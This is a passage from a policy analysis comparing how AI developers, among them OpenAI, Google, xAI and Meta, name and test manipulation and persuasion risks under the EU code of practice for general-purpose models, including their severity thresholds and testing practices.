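| OpenAI | Signed | Named as a risk since May 2026; exploratory, with no published tiers; prefers monitoring after release |
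| Meta | Refused to sign | No such area in its 2026 framework |

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, assesses manipulation alongside weapons and cyberattacks in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). It describes the assessment as following its own framework.

OpenAI signed more of the code than xAI did, but its approach doesn't seem to meet the code's requirement for measurable tiers. OpenAI may have a tier it hasn't published, because it describes its governance framework as a public summary of the framework it uses under the code.

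Google's studies give some support to OpenAI's case for monitoring manipulation after release. Their results varied so much by subject and country that a test before release may reveal little about an influence campaign in, for example, Brazil. King also cautions that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. But monitoring has limits too, because a company can count the fake accounts it closes without learning how many voters they influenced. A developer could both test before release and monitor afterwards, and the test would at least show whether a new model was more persuasive than the last one.

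Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. The European Commission does not list Meta as a signatory. The outcome closest to manipulation in Meta's 2026 framework is large-scale fraud. The framework therefore gives Meta a reason to test whether a model can manipulate people into handing over their savings, but not whether it can manipulate voters.

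The comparison fits the idea that signing the code leads a company to name manipulation, although Meta differs from the others in many ways. Meta may assess manipulation in documents it doesn't publish, since the AI Act still applies to it. Anthropic signed the code, but its main framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has no threshold for manipulation.

Developers can test for a capability without a legal duty, however. In July 2025, before the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covered persuasion and manipulation among seven risk areas, following a framework the lab had written with Concordia AI. Google's research on manipulation also predates its threshold, since its report draws on a 2024 classification of persuasive harms that Akbulut and colleagues describe as their own prior work.

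### Why some capabilities go untested

The requirement that harm be "instantaneous or irremediable" may explain why persuasion disappeared from OpenAI's framework. Google has no such requirement, and it tests for manipulation even though it regards the resulting harm as slow. But OpenAI's governance framework doesn't have the requirement either, and OpenAI still hasn't published a manipulation tier, so dropping the requirement wasn't enough to bring the testing back.

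The requirement also can't explain some other gaps. Coggins and colleagues point out that OpenAI doesn't ask for evaluation or research on lethal autonomous weapons or high-yield explosives. Both kill people instantly and permanently, so both would easily meet the fifth criterion. OpenAI might think general-purpose models add little to these dangers, but that would be a judgement about whether the risk is new or plausible.

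OpenAI's high bar for severity better explains the removal of persuasion and fits the company's own explanation. Coggins and colleagues cite press reports alleging that persuasive chatbots contributed to people's deaths. Even if the allegations are true, such deaths, though permanent, may never reach the thousands that OpenAI's definition requires. Manipulation returned as a named risk in a document with a much lower bar.

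Google also limits its manipulation threshold to severe harm. The lower levels Google DeepMind added in April 2026 cover weapons and misalignment but not manipulation. A campaign that swung one city's election might therefore fall below every level Google has set.

Measurability is a weaker explanation for why OpenAI doesn't track persuasion, because OpenAI graded it in 2024 and Google now publishes odds ratios for it. Measurability matters more for nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI, which OpenAI left untracked partly because it couldn't yet study them well enough.

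Developers are also inconsistent about requiring measurement. Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro lists a "concentration of economic power" among the dangers of automating AI research. Google calls these scenarios abstract and uncertain and doesn't estimate how likely they are or how much harm they would do. Instead, it tests models on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that each take a person several hours. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.27 on average, where 1 matches a human-written solution, and Google still placed it below the alert threshold. Google accepts an indirect measure for a danger it can't quantify, and it could do the same for surveillance.

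Time is probably a bigger obstacle than money for companies of this size. If each participant received $15, payments would have come to about $9,000 for Google's study of 610 people and about $150,000 for all nine studies. But researchers must also design each study, get ethics approval and recruit participants, whereas they can rerun an automated benchmark whenever a model changes. Google's decision not to report a new study for Gemini 3.8 Flash fits this explanation, although Google said the reason was that the model's relevant abilities hadn't materially increased.

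Legal duty explains why companies name manipulation better than it explains how they test it. The code requires Google, xAI and OpenAI to assess manipulation, but OpenAI has published much less about how it does so. The code may have influenced Google, which added its manipulation threshold two months after the final text appeared, but Google had begun researching the subject earlier.

OpenAI's documents can't show how much each of these causes matters, because several things changed between April 2025 and May 2026. The governance framework lacks the irremediability requirement, has a far lower severity bar and addresses new laws, and any of these could explain why manipulation reappeared. Google's threshold and published tests appeared within two months of each other, and both may have come from the same group of researchers pressing for attention to the subject.

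Google's framework doesn't cover entrenchment, even though it doesn't require harm to be irremediable or to meet a numerical threshold for severity. Removing the word "irremediable" from OpenAI's framework would therefore probably not lead to tests for entrenchment unless OpenAI also named entrenchment as a risk.

OpenAI could clear up part of the question by disclosing which of its five criteria persuasion did not meet. The EU's AI Office may be able to find out more, because signatories must describe in their reports to it how they identified systemic risks. If the office published a summary of the risks companies considered and dropped, and why they dropped them, outsiders could compare those reasons with the tests on the system cards.
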